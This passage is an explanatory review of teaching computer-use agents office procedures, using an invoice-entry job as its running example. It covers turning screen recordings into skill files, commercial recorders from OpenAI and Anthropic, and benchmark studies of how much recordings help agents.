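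Their paper also has a useful calculation for deciding whether a list of rules is nearly complete. Suppose T documents in a row have revealed no new kind of exception. With 95% confidence, the chance p that the next document reveals one is then at most

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/T) ≈ 3 / T

For 200 invoices, this is 1.5%, so a month without surprises is compatible with a rate of three new kinds of case a month. The formula assumes that each month brings a similar mix of documents, which would not hold at the end of the financial year. It also assumes that people report what went wrong. Li and Zhao warn that a permanent record of failures with names attached gives employees a reason to keep quiet. A list of exceptions may therefore stop growing only because employees have stopped reporting them.

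### When writing the rules pays off

One objection to all this is the effort of writing, which *UI-Mate* gave as the reason why requests are short. For a recurring job, the number of months until the writing has paid for itself is

months = W / (N × (t − c) / 60 − u)

W is the number of hours spent collecting, writing and trying out the rules, and N is the number of invoices a month. Entering an invoice by hand takes t minutes, checking the agent's entry takes a person c minutes, and keeping the rules current takes u hours a month.

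Suppose the clerk handles 200 invoices a month at 3 minutes each, or 10 hours in total. Two days of interviews and observation plus a day of writing and trials make W = 24 hours. If checking takes 1 minute per entry and upkeep takes 1 hour a month, the agent saves 200 × 2 / 60 − 1 = 5.7 hours a month and makes up the setup time in a little over four months. These numbers are invented and leave out the cost of running the agent. If the writer could recall all six rules and write them down in an hour, the agent would make up that time within the first week.

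The result depends more on how long it takes to check entries than on how long it takes to write the rules. If a person needs 2.7 minutes to check each entry, the saving disappears, however quickly somebody wrote the rules. An office with 20 invoices a month would never break even on these assumptions, because upkeep alone takes longer than the 40 minutes the agent saves. Measured returns are scarce. According to Bakal, 67 engineers at Yahoo estimated that they saved 2.6 hours a week on average with a library of 87 skill files, but this was for software work.

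The same arithmetic can be applied to single rules, and by that measure the objection is partly right. If an agent gets four credit notes wrong a month, and each wrong entry takes 15 minutes to find and reverse, the corrections take an hour a month. A rule that takes half an hour to write saves that much time in two weeks. For an exception that comes up once a year, recovering the half hour takes two years, and by then the rule may have changed. It is better to write one line that sends such documents to the clerk. A rare mistake that does more harm than wasting time, such as a payment to a forged bank account, justifies a written rule even if it has never happened.

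## Recording a demonstration and turning it into a reusable procedure

A recording of the clerk at work can show the agent where things are in the payables system, which the written rules don't cover. But a raw recording is just a video and a list of clicks at pixel positions, good only for replaying the same invoice on the same screen. Before the agent can use it for the next invoice, the clicks have to be converted into steps that describe their purpose, such as "fill in the posting date" instead of "click at (640, 402)".

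Software now does most of the conversion from recording to written procedure, but a person still has to choose what to record, add what the screen doesn't show and check the text.

### Preparing and recording the case

A screen recorder captures whatever is visible, including things unrelated to the task. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills*, the help page for its recording feature, warns users not to type passwords or display private conversations, and tells them to close anything they don't want captured. Invoices usually show the supplier's bank details, so the clerk should ideally record the demonstration with an invented invoice in a test copy of the payables system.

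OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, the guide to a similar feature, recommends realistic inputs. It also helps to make every value different, because if the invoice number and the amount are both 100, an observer can't tell which one the clerk copied into which field.

OpenAI advises users to keep the recording short but complete, and to stop when the task is done rather than go on to unrelated cleanup. If the clerk corrects a supplier's phone number along the way, the software may mistake the correction for a step in the procedure. To guard against this, *Work2Skill* (2026), a research system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and several partners, instructs the model that writes the procedure to treat a recorded change as evidence of how the application works, and to tell an agent to repeat the change only if the task requires it.

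The final check belongs in the recording. If the clerk opens the supplier's record after saving and looks at its status, the procedure can include that check. If she stops after saving, nothing on the screen shows whether the supplier was put on hold.

The clerk should also talk while she works. Anthropic suggests this because speech can explain why someone skips a step or how they choose between two options. Speech also captures steps where she only looks at something. For example, checking that an amount is below 10,000 produces no click or keystroke, so the recorder misses it unless she mentions it.

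Finally, someone should check that the recorded entry is correct. *Work2Skill* discarded recordings that omitted key operations or ended in a wrong state.

### Finding out what the clerk clicked

The recorder receives video frames, mouse and keyboard events and information about the window's controls as separate streams. WorkRecorder, the recording program in *Work2Skill*, places them all on the timeline of the video. In a recording with pauses, an event's position is

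t = d + (e − f)

where d is the total length of the earlier segments, e is the time of the event, and f is the time of the first video frame in the current segment. Suppose the clerk records for 40 seconds, pauses to answer the phone, and clicks a field 1.2 seconds after the first frame of the second segment. The click belongs at 41.2 seconds. Counting from the first frame, and not from the moment she pressed the record button, avoids an error equal to the time the video takes to start.

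Screenshots show what was on the screen around each event. *OmegaUse-SOP* (Xiao, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Baidu that saves a screenshot just before each action, to show what the person was looking at when deciding what to do. WorkRecorder also tries to save one afterwards, once the screen has stopped changing. A warning that appeared after a click would be visible only in this later screenshot.

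Next, the software must work out which control the person used. A click at (640, 402) may fall inside the window, a form within that window and the posting-date field within the form. Programs provide a structured list of their controls, called the accessibility tree, for screen readers and similar tools. It gives each control's name, role and outline. WorkRecorder finds the elements whose outline contains the point and favours small, interactive ones, so it would choose the date field over the form.

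These matches can be wrong. When WorkRecorder has no control for a click, it may use the nearest suitable accessibility event within three seconds. A clerk who moves quickly through a form could visit several fields in that time. *Work2Skill* doesn't report how often the matches are correct.

Some programs, especially old ones, provide little or nothing in the accessibility tree. OmegaUse-SOP suits these programs because it works from screenshots instead. It detects the buttons and text in the screenshot, crops the element at the clicked position, and has a model describe it. The model is also given the screen before the click and, if available, after it. It may still have to guess what an unlabelled icon means.

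### One invoice as raw events and as a skill file

Here is an invented recording of the clerk entering an invoice on 1 April. The letterhead reads "Harlow Paper".

| Time | Raw event | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 0:04 | Click at (212, 148) | Button "New invoice" |
| 0:09 | Click at (640, 231), then the keys h, a, r, l, o, w | Search field "Supplier" |
| 0:13 | Click at (655, 274) | List item "Harlow Paper Supplies Ltd" |
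| 0:19 | Click at (640, 288), then HP-2207 | Text field "Invoice number" |
| 0:26 | Click at (640, 326), then 4471 | Text field "Purchase order" |
| 0:33 | Click at (640, 364), then 28.03 | Date field "Invoice date" |
| 0:41 | Click at (640, 402), then 01.04 | Date field "Posting date" |
| 0:44 | Speech: "March is closed, so this goes on the first day of the open month." | |
| 0:52 | Click at (640, 440), then 385.00 | Text field "Amount" |
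| 1:03 | Click at (1180, 902) | Button "Save" |
| 1:08 | Click at (1420, 120) | Link "Supplier record"; its status reads "Active" |

The table already combines the individual key presses in each field. The next step is to group these events into larger parts of the job: finding the supplier, filling in the form, and saving and checking. Using these parts as headings makes the file easier for a person to review, though Xing and colleagues' experiment gave only weak evidence that such headings help an agent. *Work2Skill* keeps parts in one file if they share information or must happen in a certain order, as these three do.

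The software then has to separate the values that stay the same from those that change. This recording also contains values that follow from a rule.

| Value in the recording | How it behaves | What the skill file should contain |
|---|---|---|
| "New invoice", "Save" | Stays the same | The name of the button |
| HP-2207, 4471, 28 March, 385.00 | Comes from each invoice | An instruction to copy it from the document |
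| Harlow Paper Supplies Ltd | Comes from the supplier register | An instruction to choose the name in the register |
| 1 April | Follows from the closed-month rule | The rule |

A model that turns a recording into a reusable procedure can generalize too little or too much. *Work2Skill* reproduces a skill file that GPT-5.5 wrote from a recording of a restaurant booking. The file takes the restaurant, date and number of guests from the new task, but its steps still include looking for alternatives in the Scranton area, where the original task was set, so a user elsewhere would have to correct them. Changing "above 10,000" to "large amounts" would generalize too much. *Work2Skill* therefore instructs the model to keep exact formulas and thresholds when it replaces names and dates.

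After a person has added the remaining rules, the skill file might look like this:

```
---
name: enter-supplier-invoice
description: Use when entering supplier invoices or credit notes
  in the payables system.
---

You need: the document, the supplier register, the list of
closed months, and the department head's mailbox.

FIND THE SUPPLIER
1. Click "New invoice".
2. Search in the "Supplier" field. Choose the name in the
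   register, even if the letterhead differs.

FILL IN THE FORM
3. Copy the invoice number, purchase order number, invoice date
   and amount from the document.
4. Posting date: if the invoice's month is closed, use the first
   day of the open month. Otherwise use the invoice's own date.

SAVE AND CHECK
5. Compare the form with the document, then click "Save".
6. Open "Supplier record". The status must be "Active".
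   If it is "On hold", stop and tell the accountants.

RULES ADDED BY THE CLERK (apply before saving)
- No purchase order number: don't enter the document. Send it to
  the department head's queue.
- Credit note: enter the amount as negative, against the
  original invoice.
- Amount above 10,000: attach the approval e-mail.
- Invoice would take the supplier over its limit: don't save.
  Refer it to the accountants.
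- Never change bank details or payment terms.
```

Most of the first six steps come from clicks and screenshots, but the condition in step 4 comes from what the clerk said aloud. The recorded invoice had a purchase order number and a small amount, so the recording contained nothing about the rules the clerk added.

The clerk or a colleague should then read the whole file. They can quickly test it by searching for values from the recording, such as "Harlow" or "1 April", which should no longer appear. *Work2Skill* automatically checks that the file has a name, a description and some content, and that the model reread it after the last change. It also flags screen coordinates and timestamps left in the text. None of these checks shows that the procedure works, and the system doesn't test it before finishing.

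### OpenAI's and Anthropic's recorders

Two commercial products now follow this approach. OpenAI introduced Record & Replay on 18 June 2026, according to the release notes in *ChatGPT Business* (2026). It was first available in the Codex app for macOS, and *ChatGPT can learn your repetitive tasks by watching you* (Tom's Guide) also describes it in ChatGPT Work. Anthropic released "Record a skill" in July as part of Cowork in its Mac app.

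In OpenAI's version, the user explains the goal, approves the recording and performs the task. OpenAI recommends saying beforehand which inputs will vary. Codex then drafts a skill that covers when to use the procedure, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow and how to verify the result. For the next case, the user starts a new conversation, asks for the skill and supplies the new values.

After reviewing the recording, Anthropic's recorder shows a proposal card, and the user can read the proposed skill before saving or dismissing it. If the recording overlaps with an existing skill, Claude proposes changes to that skill, so a week later the clerk could demonstrate how to handle a credit note and add that to the same procedure.

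| | OpenAI, Record & Replay | Anthropic, Record a skill |
|---|---|---|
| What it captures | Actions and window content | Screen video, clicks, typing and, with the microphone on, speech |
| Maximum length | None stated; runs until the user stops it | About 10 minutes |
| What the user can change | Ask Codex to refine the draft | Read the proposal before saving, then edit, share or delete the skill |
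| Where it isn't available | At launch, the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland | Windows, ordinary chat, and the Free and Enterprise plans |
| What the company keeps | The guide's June version gives no retention period | No video or audio; screenshots stay in the Cowork task until someone deletes it |

The OpenAI column is based on the company's June guide, so availability may have changed. An organisation's administrators can also turn the feature off by disabling computer use in Codex.

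At three minutes an invoice, Anthropic's recording limit allows three entries, enough for an ordinary invoice and a credit note. When the time runs out, the app sends Claude everything captured so far, as if the user had clicked "Done". Someone who forgets that the recorder is running could therefore send whatever they open next. An accounts department may also care more about the screenshots that remain than about the deleted video, since a single screenshot can show a supplier's bank details.

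Both companies expect the user to add what the recording lacks. OpenAI's guide gives naming conventions, default values and decision points as examples of hidden preferences to add afterwards.

Anthropic stores the result as a skill.md file, the format described in the previous section. Vaughan (2026) writes in *Record and Replay*, a blog post on OpenAI's feature, that a skill recorded in Codex works unchanged in Claude Code and several other programs. Another program may be able to read the file, but it still needs a way to carry out the steps.

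An agent can learn a procedure from a recording and still be unable to carry it out. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex can now watch you work once and repeat the task* gives uploading a YouTube video as an example of what users can record. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, tried a similar upload with Anthropic's recorder. Claude learned the steps but couldn't complete them, because Safari didn't support the browser actions it needed and the route through Chrome couldn't handle the large file. An office could run into the same problem if the clerk attaches approval e-mails by dragging them between two programs. It helps to test whether the agent can perform such a step before spending time on the rest of the procedure.

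### What Work2Skill measured

Neither company's guide gives a success rate for recorded skills. *Work2Skill*, published in October 2026, reports one for a similar system. Its researchers collected 350 successful recordings, covering 64 tasks from *MYPCBENCH*'s simulated personal desktop and 286 from OSWorld-Verified. The *MYPCBENCH* recordings last about two minutes each and contain 32 actions on average.

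A model turned each recording into one or more skill files. It could check the list of actions, the screenshots or a stretch of video as needed, then revise its draft. For the restaurant booking, GPT-5.5 made 30 tool calls and viewed 22 screenshots as well as frames from the video.

The researchers compared the results with those of two other systems from 2026. ShowUI-Aloha describes each recorded action from an image of the whole screen and a close-up of the target. Demo2Tutorial compares screenshots from before and after an action and produces an illustrated tutorial. Both run their stages in a fixed order. The researchers removed the pictures from Demo2Tutorial's tutorial and kept only the action descriptions from ShowUI-Aloha, so that every agent received guidance in the same form. The comparison may therefore underrate both systems in their original form.

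The table shows how many of the 64 *MYPCBENCH* tasks each model completed in full. By default, each model wrote the skill files it later used.

| Model | No guidance | ShowUI-Aloha | Demo2Tutorial | Work2Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 (23.4%) | 24 (37.5%) | 24 (37.5%) | 31 (48.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 (42.2%) | 22 (34.4%) | 27 (42.2%) | 32 (50.0%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 6 (9.4%) | 8 (12.5%) | 6 (9.4%) | 13 (20.3%) |
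| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 (6.3%) | 2 (3.1%) | 4 (6.3%) | 8 (12.5%) |

GPT-5.5 completed twice as many tasks with Work2Skill's skill files. Its partial score rose less sharply, from 74.7 to 85.3 out of 100, because it was already meeting most of the requirements. In the restaurant task, for example, the user wanted a table for ten, a look at three alternatives in case the restaurant was full, and the best two saved as favourites. With guidance from either of the other systems, GPT-5.5 booked the table but left the alternatives unfinished, scoring 55. With Work2Skill's file, which placed the final confirmation after the work on the alternatives, it scored 100.

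The gains on OSWorld-Verified were smaller. With skill files, GPT-5.5 completed 22 more of the 286 tasks than without them, and Opus 4.8 completed only four more. The instructions on that test tend to be more explicit and the software more familiar, so a recording probably added less useful information.

In these comparisons, the agents repeated the tasks that people had recorded, but an accounts department needs a skill that works on next month's invoices. In a test closer to that need, the researchers changed the requirements of all 64 *MYPCBENCH* tasks and reused the old skill files. For example, a Friday evening flight to New York with a left-side seat became a Tuesday morning flight to Philadelphia with a right-side seat. Partial scores were 3.9 to 8.6 points higher with the skill files than without them, depending on the model.

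Full completion on the changed tasks also improved with the skill files, but GPT-5.5's gain was much smaller than before, from 24 tasks to 30. With the files, it completed almost as many tasks as the 31 it had completed in the original set. The gain shrank mainly because GPT-5.5 completed nine more of the changed tasks than of the originals without the files, which the paper doesn't explain. The doubling on the original tasks therefore depends partly on an unusually low starting point, and six extra tasks out of 64 is a better guide to what a recording might contribute to new cases.

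The guidance also came with a reminder to verify the result before finishing, which the agents without guidance didn't get. GPT-5.5 completed at least nine more of the original tasks with each kind of guidance, so the reminder may account for some of its gain. It can't account for all of the results, because Opus 4.8 completed no more tasks with ShowUI-Aloha or Demo2Tutorial than without guidance. The agents on *MYPCBENCH* could also type commands instead of clicking, so the results don't measure only work done through the screen.

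#### Which parts of the recording mattered

The researchers then had GPT-5.5 write the skill files from less evidence and reran the original 64 tasks. Removing any one of three things (the selected screenshots, the control names, or the log of keys and clicks) reduced the number of completed tasks from 31 to between 17 and 22. Removing the screenshots lowered the partial score most, by 10.6 points. A written list of actions with control names worked better than video alone, but neither matched the full recording.

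It seems reasonable to conclude that a recorder should save more than video, but the exact drops in completed tasks are less reliable. Removing the log reduced the number of completed tasks by 14, even though the separate list of actions was still available. However, the researchers also removed the marks showing where the person had clicked in the screenshots, so the missing log may not have caused the drop. With any one source missing, GPT-5.5 also completed fewer tasks than with either ShowUI-Aloha or Demo2Tutorial, which is hard to explain unless chance considerably affected the results.

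#### Whether another model can use the skill

A company might have a strong model write the skill once and a cheaper one use it for the monthly work. *Work2Skill* tested this by having GPT-5.5 and the small Qwen3.5-9B use each other's skill files.

| Model doing the tasks | No skill | Skill by Qwen3.5-9B | Skill by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 of 64 | 8 of 64 | 9 of 64 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 of 64 | 25 of 64 | 31 of 64 |

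The small model could use the better skill files but completed only one more task with them than with its own. A good procedure didn't make up for the model's weakness in carrying out the steps. Writing a skill on *MYPCBENCH* took GPT-5.5 about 335,000 tokens, nearly twice as many as it used for ShowUI-Aloha or Demo2Tutorial. For a job that comes up 200 times a month, paying for the stronger model to write the skill makes sense, but if a weaker model then does the job, correcting its mistakes could easily cancel out the saving.

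### Rules that a person adds to the recording

*Work2Skill* produced its skill files without a person filling in the gaps, whereas OmegaUse-SOP, published in September 2026, includes a person in the process. It has four stages: Observe records the expert, Reason turns each action into a written instruction, Configure lets a person add rules and mark the values that change, and Execute gives the agent the information for one step at a time.

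Xiao and colleagues tested it with a power-sector client on five tasks in PVsyst, a program for designing solar power systems: importing weather data, setting the panel angle, configuring the grid-connected system, entering detailed energy losses and running the simulation. Experts judged the results.

| Model | Tasks passed from a short instruction | Tasks passed with OmegaUse-SOP |
|---|---|---|
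| Qwen3-VL | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

When Xiao and colleagues removed the Reason stage and gave Qwen3-VL the raw events, it passed only two tasks, compared with one when it had no recording. So a list of clicks and coordinates was of little use to the model until another step had described what they meant.

Each result is the best of three attempts, so the table doesn't show that the agents are reliable. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts, its chance of passing a task under this rule is

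1 − (1 − p)³

Under the best-of-three rule, a task counts as passed if any of three attempts succeeds, so an agent that succeeds half the time would have an 87.5% chance of passing a given task. One that succeeds 70% of the time would have about an 87% chance of passing all five tasks, but in the invoice job its 30% failure rate would mean 60 failed entries a month. The same rule applied to the short instructions, so the improvement may well be real, but five tasks are too few to estimate its size.

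Professional work depends on conventions, checks and preferences that clicks and screenshots may not show, so in the Configure stage the person configuring the procedure writes these down. They also mark the values that change, as in the table for the Harlow invoice.

The two added rules that Xiao and colleagues include in their paper are more basic than this explanation suggests. An expert had noticed that the model sometimes clicked the wrong arrow when changing the number of solar modules, so the first rule is that the down arrow decreases the value and the up arrow increases it. The second was added because the model sometimes kept a value from the recording or from earlier inputs when the user had asked for a different one, such as a panel angle of 35 degrees. A trained employee wouldn't need either rule. Both compensate for the agent's mistakes, so interviewing the expert about how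 to design a solar plant would not have revealed them.

The paper doesn't test the system without Configure, so readers can't tell how much these additions contributed to the 15 passes. It also doesn't report a test on tasks that weren't used to write the rules. An office that adds rules after watching its agent fail on ten invoices should therefore test the finished procedure on ten different invoices.

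## Using a demonstration on a case that differs from it

The clerk recorded the entry of one invoice from Harlow Paper, and the agent has to enter others. Most will differ from it only in the supplier, the dates and the amounts. A few will be credit notes or lack an order number, and sometimes the software will show a message that didn't appear during the recording. At each step the agent has to decide whether to do what the clerk did.

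Agent designers have tried two ways of using a recording less rigidly than a macro does. In one, the agent carries out every recorded step in order, but finds each control on the current screen and checks the effect before continuing. In the other, the agent treats the recording as advice and departs from it when the situation on screen requires a different step.

### Following the recorded steps closely

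Li, Hultquist and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Agent*, describe a Microsoft system that follows a recording closely. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, turns each recorded action into a written instruction that describes the control, its place on the screen and the expected effect. For example, one instruction is to click the star in Chrome's address bar, which opens the "Bookmark added" window. The agent then repeats this cycle for every instruction:

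1. A second model finds the control on the current screen.
2. GPT-4o writes the code for the click or keystrokes, and the agent runs it.
3. GPT-4o compares the screenshots from before and after to judge whether the action had the intended effect. The paper calls this part the verifier, although it judges single steps rather than the finished work.
4. If the step failed, a "backtracker" tries to restore the earlier screen, for instance by closing a window, and the agent tries again. After a few failed recoveries it gives up or asks for a person.

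The case for so much checking is that errors multiply. If the steps succeed independently of one another, the chance of completing the whole task is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where pᵢ is the chance that step i succeeds. With 20 steps at 95% each, P is only about 36%. If the agent noticed every failed step and could retry it once under the same conditions, each step would succeed 99.75% of the time, and P would rise to about 95%. Real checks and recoveries are less reliable than that.

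Li and colleagues randomly sampled 20 of the 130 OSWorld tasks that three leading open-source agents had all failed. Given a recording of a person doing each task, Instruction Agent completed 12 (60%). It completed nine without the backtracker and eight without the backtracker or the step checks.

The paper compares this 60% with 0% for the three other agents, but that 0% results from how the researchers chose the tasks. Those agents might have passed some of the 20 tasks on another attempt. The paper also doesn't report how its own agent performs without a recording, so the recording's contribution is unknown.

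More importantly for the invoices, each recording showed the same task that the agent then had to do. In the sample run, the agent bookmarks the web pages of four researchers. The 21 instructions include the researchers' names, so somebody would have to rewrite the instructions for a different group. Li and colleagues expect that small edits will often be enough to adapt a recording to a similar task, but they didn't test this.

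The sample run also skips the check after typing. The agent types only a folder name there, but entering an invoice is mostly typing, and a wrong amount would go unnoticed. The backtracker is supposed to deal with unexpected pop-up windows, but in the payables system such a window could be a warning about a supplier's limit. An agent that expected the form to close might dismiss the warning and click "Save" again. Returning to the earlier screen wouldn't take the supplier off hold.

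### Treating the recording as advice

The Tencent agent in *UI-Mate* has more freedom to depart from a recording. Software first divides the recording into subtasks, each with three parts:

s = (ℓ, v, u)

Here ℓ is the goal of the subtask, v is a condition that shows when it is complete, and u is the list of recorded actions, described in words without screen coordinates. For the first part of the Harlow recording, ℓ could be "find the supplier", v "the form shows the supplier's name from the register", and u the clerk's clicks and typing.

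A pointer, n, marks the current subtask. At each step, the agent receives its usual inputs and a view of the recording. This view lists the goals of all the subtasks, marked as done, current or upcoming, but gives the completion condition and detailed actions for only the current one. The Tencent team found that showing the whole recording at once could confuse the model about its progress, so that it followed steps from later stages.

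When the screen meets condition v, the agent reports the subtask complete, and the pointer advances:

n ← min(n + 1, N)

N is the number of subtasks, so the pointer stops at the last one. Progress therefore depends on what is on the screen, not on how many actions the agent has taken. If the recording and the screen conflict, the agent is supposed to go by the screen. It can skip a recorded click that is no longer needed or add one that the recording lacks.

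Models don't reliably adapt a demonstration to a different case by themselves, so the team trained UI-Mate to do it. In most training examples, the recording matched what was on the screen. In some it matched only partly, and in others it was irrelevant and the model had to ignore it. The team also removed small actions, such as scrolling and closing pop-ups, from the training recordings so that the model couldn't succeed by copying the next action. In use, the model gets the full list of actions.

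The design has two weaknesses that matter for invoices. The model that does the work also decides when a subtask is complete, whereas Instruction Agent makes a separate check after each click. The pointer also never moves back to an earlier subtask, so if the agent discovers while saving that it chose the wrong supplier, it has to correct this without the detailed steps for finding a supplier.

### What UI-Mate gained from recordings

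The team built a benchmark, OSWorkerBench, with 100 office tasks in 41 applications, many of which imitate products such as Slack, Gmail and Salesforce. All but one of the tasks involve at least two applications, and 17 come from finance and procurement. Programs check about five requirements per task on average. The researchers had first tested these programs on deliberately wrong results.

Strict success and progress correspond to OSWorld 2.0's full-completion and partial scores, except that progress gives some requirements more weight than others:

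progress = Σ(w × c) / Σw

where w is the weight of a requirement and c, between 0 and 1, is how far the agent met it. Suppose that entering an invoice has weight 3, and attaching the approval and notifying the department have weight 1 each. An agent that forgets the notification has a progress score of 4/5, or 80%, and no strict success.

The table shows the results for UI-Mate's larger model, which has 27 billion parameters, with and without a recording of the same task.

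| Test | Measure | Without recording | With recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 OSWorkerBench tasks | Strict success | 17.2% | 35.4% |
| 33 OSWorkerBench tasks | Progress | 67.9% | 81.1% |
| 30 OSWorld tasks | Average score | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| 10 very long tasks, mostly building a computer game | Average score | 76.8% | 81.2% |

The model attempted each of the 33 office tasks three times under each condition, for 99 runs per condition. Strict successes rose from 17 to 35, and progress improved on 28 tasks.

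Much of the benefit of a recording on the office tasks seems to come from keeping the agent from stopping early. In one task, the agent had to classify six e-mails and then update several applications for each promising customer. Without a recording, it classified all six correctly but followed up on only one of the two promising customers before declaring the task finished. The recording showed the follow-up being repeated for each promising customer, and the average score rose from 53% to 98%. Across the 33 tasks, the average run grew from 173 to 216 steps because the agent did more of the work.

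A recording can also show how to check something. The team adapted a visa application from OSWorld 2.0 that required proof of $18,000 in funding. Without a recording, UI-Mate misread the documents and uploaded a certificate for $12,000. It chose the right certificate when given a recording of someone enlarging the document, finding the relevant fields and comparing the values before submitting. The team picked this pair of runs as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

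The agent did worse on some tasks when it had a recording, even though the recording showed the same task. It completed one OSWorld task in all five runs without a recording and in none of the five with one. Scores also fell on three other OSWorld tasks and on four of the office tasks. The team suggests that the agent may have misapplied the recorded procedure or followed it when it conflicted with what was on the screen.

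The choice of tasks probably makes the OSWorld gain larger than it would be in ordinary use. The paper describes these 30 tasks as ones that UI-Mate fails without a recording and a stronger agent can solve. This selection left out most of the tasks that UI-Mate could already do, where a recording could only have lowered the score. Yet UI-Mate completed six of the 30 in all five runs without a recording, so a single failure is an unreliable measure of what an agent can do. The comparison between 40.3% and 65.8% is still fair because it uses five runs under each condition.

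### Recordings of related tasks

None of the results in the table shows whether UI-Mate can apply a recording to a different case. For the 33 office tasks, the recordings came from a stronger agent doing the same tasks. People then completed any unfinished parts, removed detours and made sure the recordings didn't reveal answers such as data values. UI-Mate therefore received a clean outline of the task it was about to do, and had few recorded values to copy by mistake.

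OSWorkerBench allows a more relevant test. For 45 of its tasks, people recorded related tasks with similar procedures but different names, values and starting conditions. *UI-Mate* gives no systematic results for these pairs and mentions only a pilot on ten of them. In the pilot, recordings helped on balance after the team repeated the recorded segment to match the number of items in the new task, but the team still considered performance too unstable to report as a main result.

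A recording of one invoice has perhaps three subtasks, and the pointer has reached the last of them by the end of the first invoice. To process a folder of 200 invoices, an office using this design would have to repeat the segment 200 times or start a new run for each invoice. *Work2Skill*'s test on changed tasks is closer to what an office needs, but it also used tasks that differed mainly in their details.

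### One recording for a whole stack of documents

The tasks of Wu, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Marathon*, resemble the invoice job more closely. Their benchmark has 100 long, repetitive tasks, such as entering a stack of receipts in an expense report, grading exam papers or filling in an insurance claim. Each task has the form

M = {m_pre, m₁, m₂, …, m_N, m_post}

The agent prepares once (m_pre), handles N documents in much the same way (m₁ to m_N), and finishes with a step such as filling in a summary (m_post). A person needs about 50 to 200 steps.

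Here the recording covers only a few of the documents, and the agent has to apply the same logic to the rest. Wu and colleagues store the recording as a graph, with a description and screenshots for each step. The agent can always see the descriptions, but it gets screenshots only for the recorded step that best matches its next planned action and for the neighbouring steps. This keeps the recording from filling the model's context window.

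They tested the method with Agent S2.5, an agent framework running on GPT-5. They also tried having a coordinating model give each document to a new agent.

| Setup | Fields correct | Subtasks correct in full |
|---|---|---|
| Agent S2.5 | 33.9% | 25.3% |
| Agent S2.5 with recording | 51.0% | 41.2% |
| Agent S2.5 with the work split up | 29.1% | 16.0% |
| Agent S2.5 with the work split up and a recording | 40.8% | 27.4% |
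| GPT-5.4 with its own computer-use function, no recording | 68.3% | 51.4% |
| People | 88.4% | 80.5% |

A subtask here usually means one document, so the middle column counts individual entries and the last counts documents without any error. The recording helped in all five areas of work. This is stronger evidence that an agent can extend a procedure to new documents than UI-Mate's results are. The size of the gain is less certain, because the paper gives two results for Agent S2.5 on business tasks without a recording, 30.6% and 40.0% of subtasks. The result with a recording is 60.4%.

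Wu and colleagues' conclusion that a recording brings a weaker agent close to the best one holds for the business tasks but not for grading and related school work. On the business tasks, Agent S2.5 with a recording came within two points of GPT-5.4. On the school work, it completed 16% of subtasks with a recording, while GPT-5.4 completed 35% without one. Agents had the most trouble when they had to combine information from several sources, which the approval rule and the supplier register also require.

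Splitting the work among several agents made the results worse because they shared a form. In one run, the first four agents entered their receipts correctly. The fifth removed receipts that earlier agents had uploaded, looked for them in the wrong folder and gave up. The sixth found the numbers already filled in, assumed its job was to upload a receipt, did so and reported success. Invoices are separate records, so using one agent per invoice should be less risky, provided each agent starts from a clean screen without a half-finished form.

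### Salesforce with and without recordings

In *SCUBA*, Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested recordings in real business software. They interviewed Salesforce users and built 300 tasks for administrators, salespeople and service staff in a test version of the platform. They made the tasks by filling in each of 60 templates with five sets of values. An agent might have to schedule a meeting with a customer and change the stage of a deal, or add a field that only certain users can see.

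| Agent | Success without recordings | Success with recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, working through the screen | 27.0% | 47.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-using agent | 16.0% | 28.9% |
| Agent S2.5 with GPT-5 | 39.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5, reading the web page's code as well as its image | 51.3% | 53.9% |

These models all date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better without help. Recordings also cut Claude 4 Sonnet's time per task from 8.0 minutes to 7.3. Dai and colleagues found that recordings mainly improved planning. Agents still missed the controls they were trying to click, which a better description of the procedure doesn't fix.

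The recordings showed "the similar or the same task", and the success rates combine both cases. If the similar tasks were other versions of the same template, a separate success rate for them would measure fairly directly how well an agent handles changed values.

The two columns may not cover the same tasks either. The success rates without recordings are consistent with a total of 300 tasks, but those with recordings are consistent with 260. For example, 47.69% is 124 out of 260. If the smaller set is the original 300 tasks with 40 left out, Claude 4 Sonnet still gained at least 16 points, because its 81 successes without recordings could have made up at most 31% of the 260. Agent S2.5's small gain is much less certain, because all 117 of its successes without recordings could have been among the 260. Its rate without recordings would then be 45%, which is higher than its rate with them.

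### Learning from public tutorial videos

Someone has probably already posted a video on how to enter an invoice in any widely used accounting program. Using such videos would save the clerk from recording the basic steps, but according to Li and colleagues, most don't include the log of clicks and keystrokes that their system needs. Even when a video shows the input, the timing of the input usually doesn't match the screen exactly. Software then has to infer the action from the difference between two frames, which is hard when a keyboard shortcut changes the screen without a visible click.

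Developers can train a model on public tutorials before anyone gives it a task. Li and colleagues mention two projects, Synatra and AgentTrek, that turned material such as written online guides into training examples. Giving a demonstration directly to a model at the time of the task has been less successful. They cite VideoWebArena and LMAct as examples, and present their step-by-step instructions as a way around the problem. *UI-Mate* provided online tutorials for its game-building tasks together with human recordings of the same tasks, so the results don't show what the tutorials contributed. It suggests collecting demonstrations from instructional videos and books in future.

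Better video models may solve the technical problems, but a public video still wouldn't contain a company's own rules. It can show where the posting-date field is and how to enter a negative amount. The person who made it doesn't know that this company sends invoices without an order number to the department head, or that someone set the software to put suppliers on hold. The video may also teach a different convention, such as typing the supplier's name from the letterhead, and an agent that follows it would break rule 4 on every invoice where the two names differ. An agent could sensibly use public material to find controls, and use the clerk's recording and written rules to decide what to enter.

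### How a recording can mislead the agent

#### Copying a value from the recording

Suppose the agent uses the Harlow recording in May, after the accountants have closed April, to enter an invoice dated 28 April. It enters the new invoice number and amount correctly but keeps the recorded posting date of 1 April, when the correct date is 1 May. The PVsyst agents described earlier made this kind of mistake when they kept a recorded panel angle although the user had asked for a different one.

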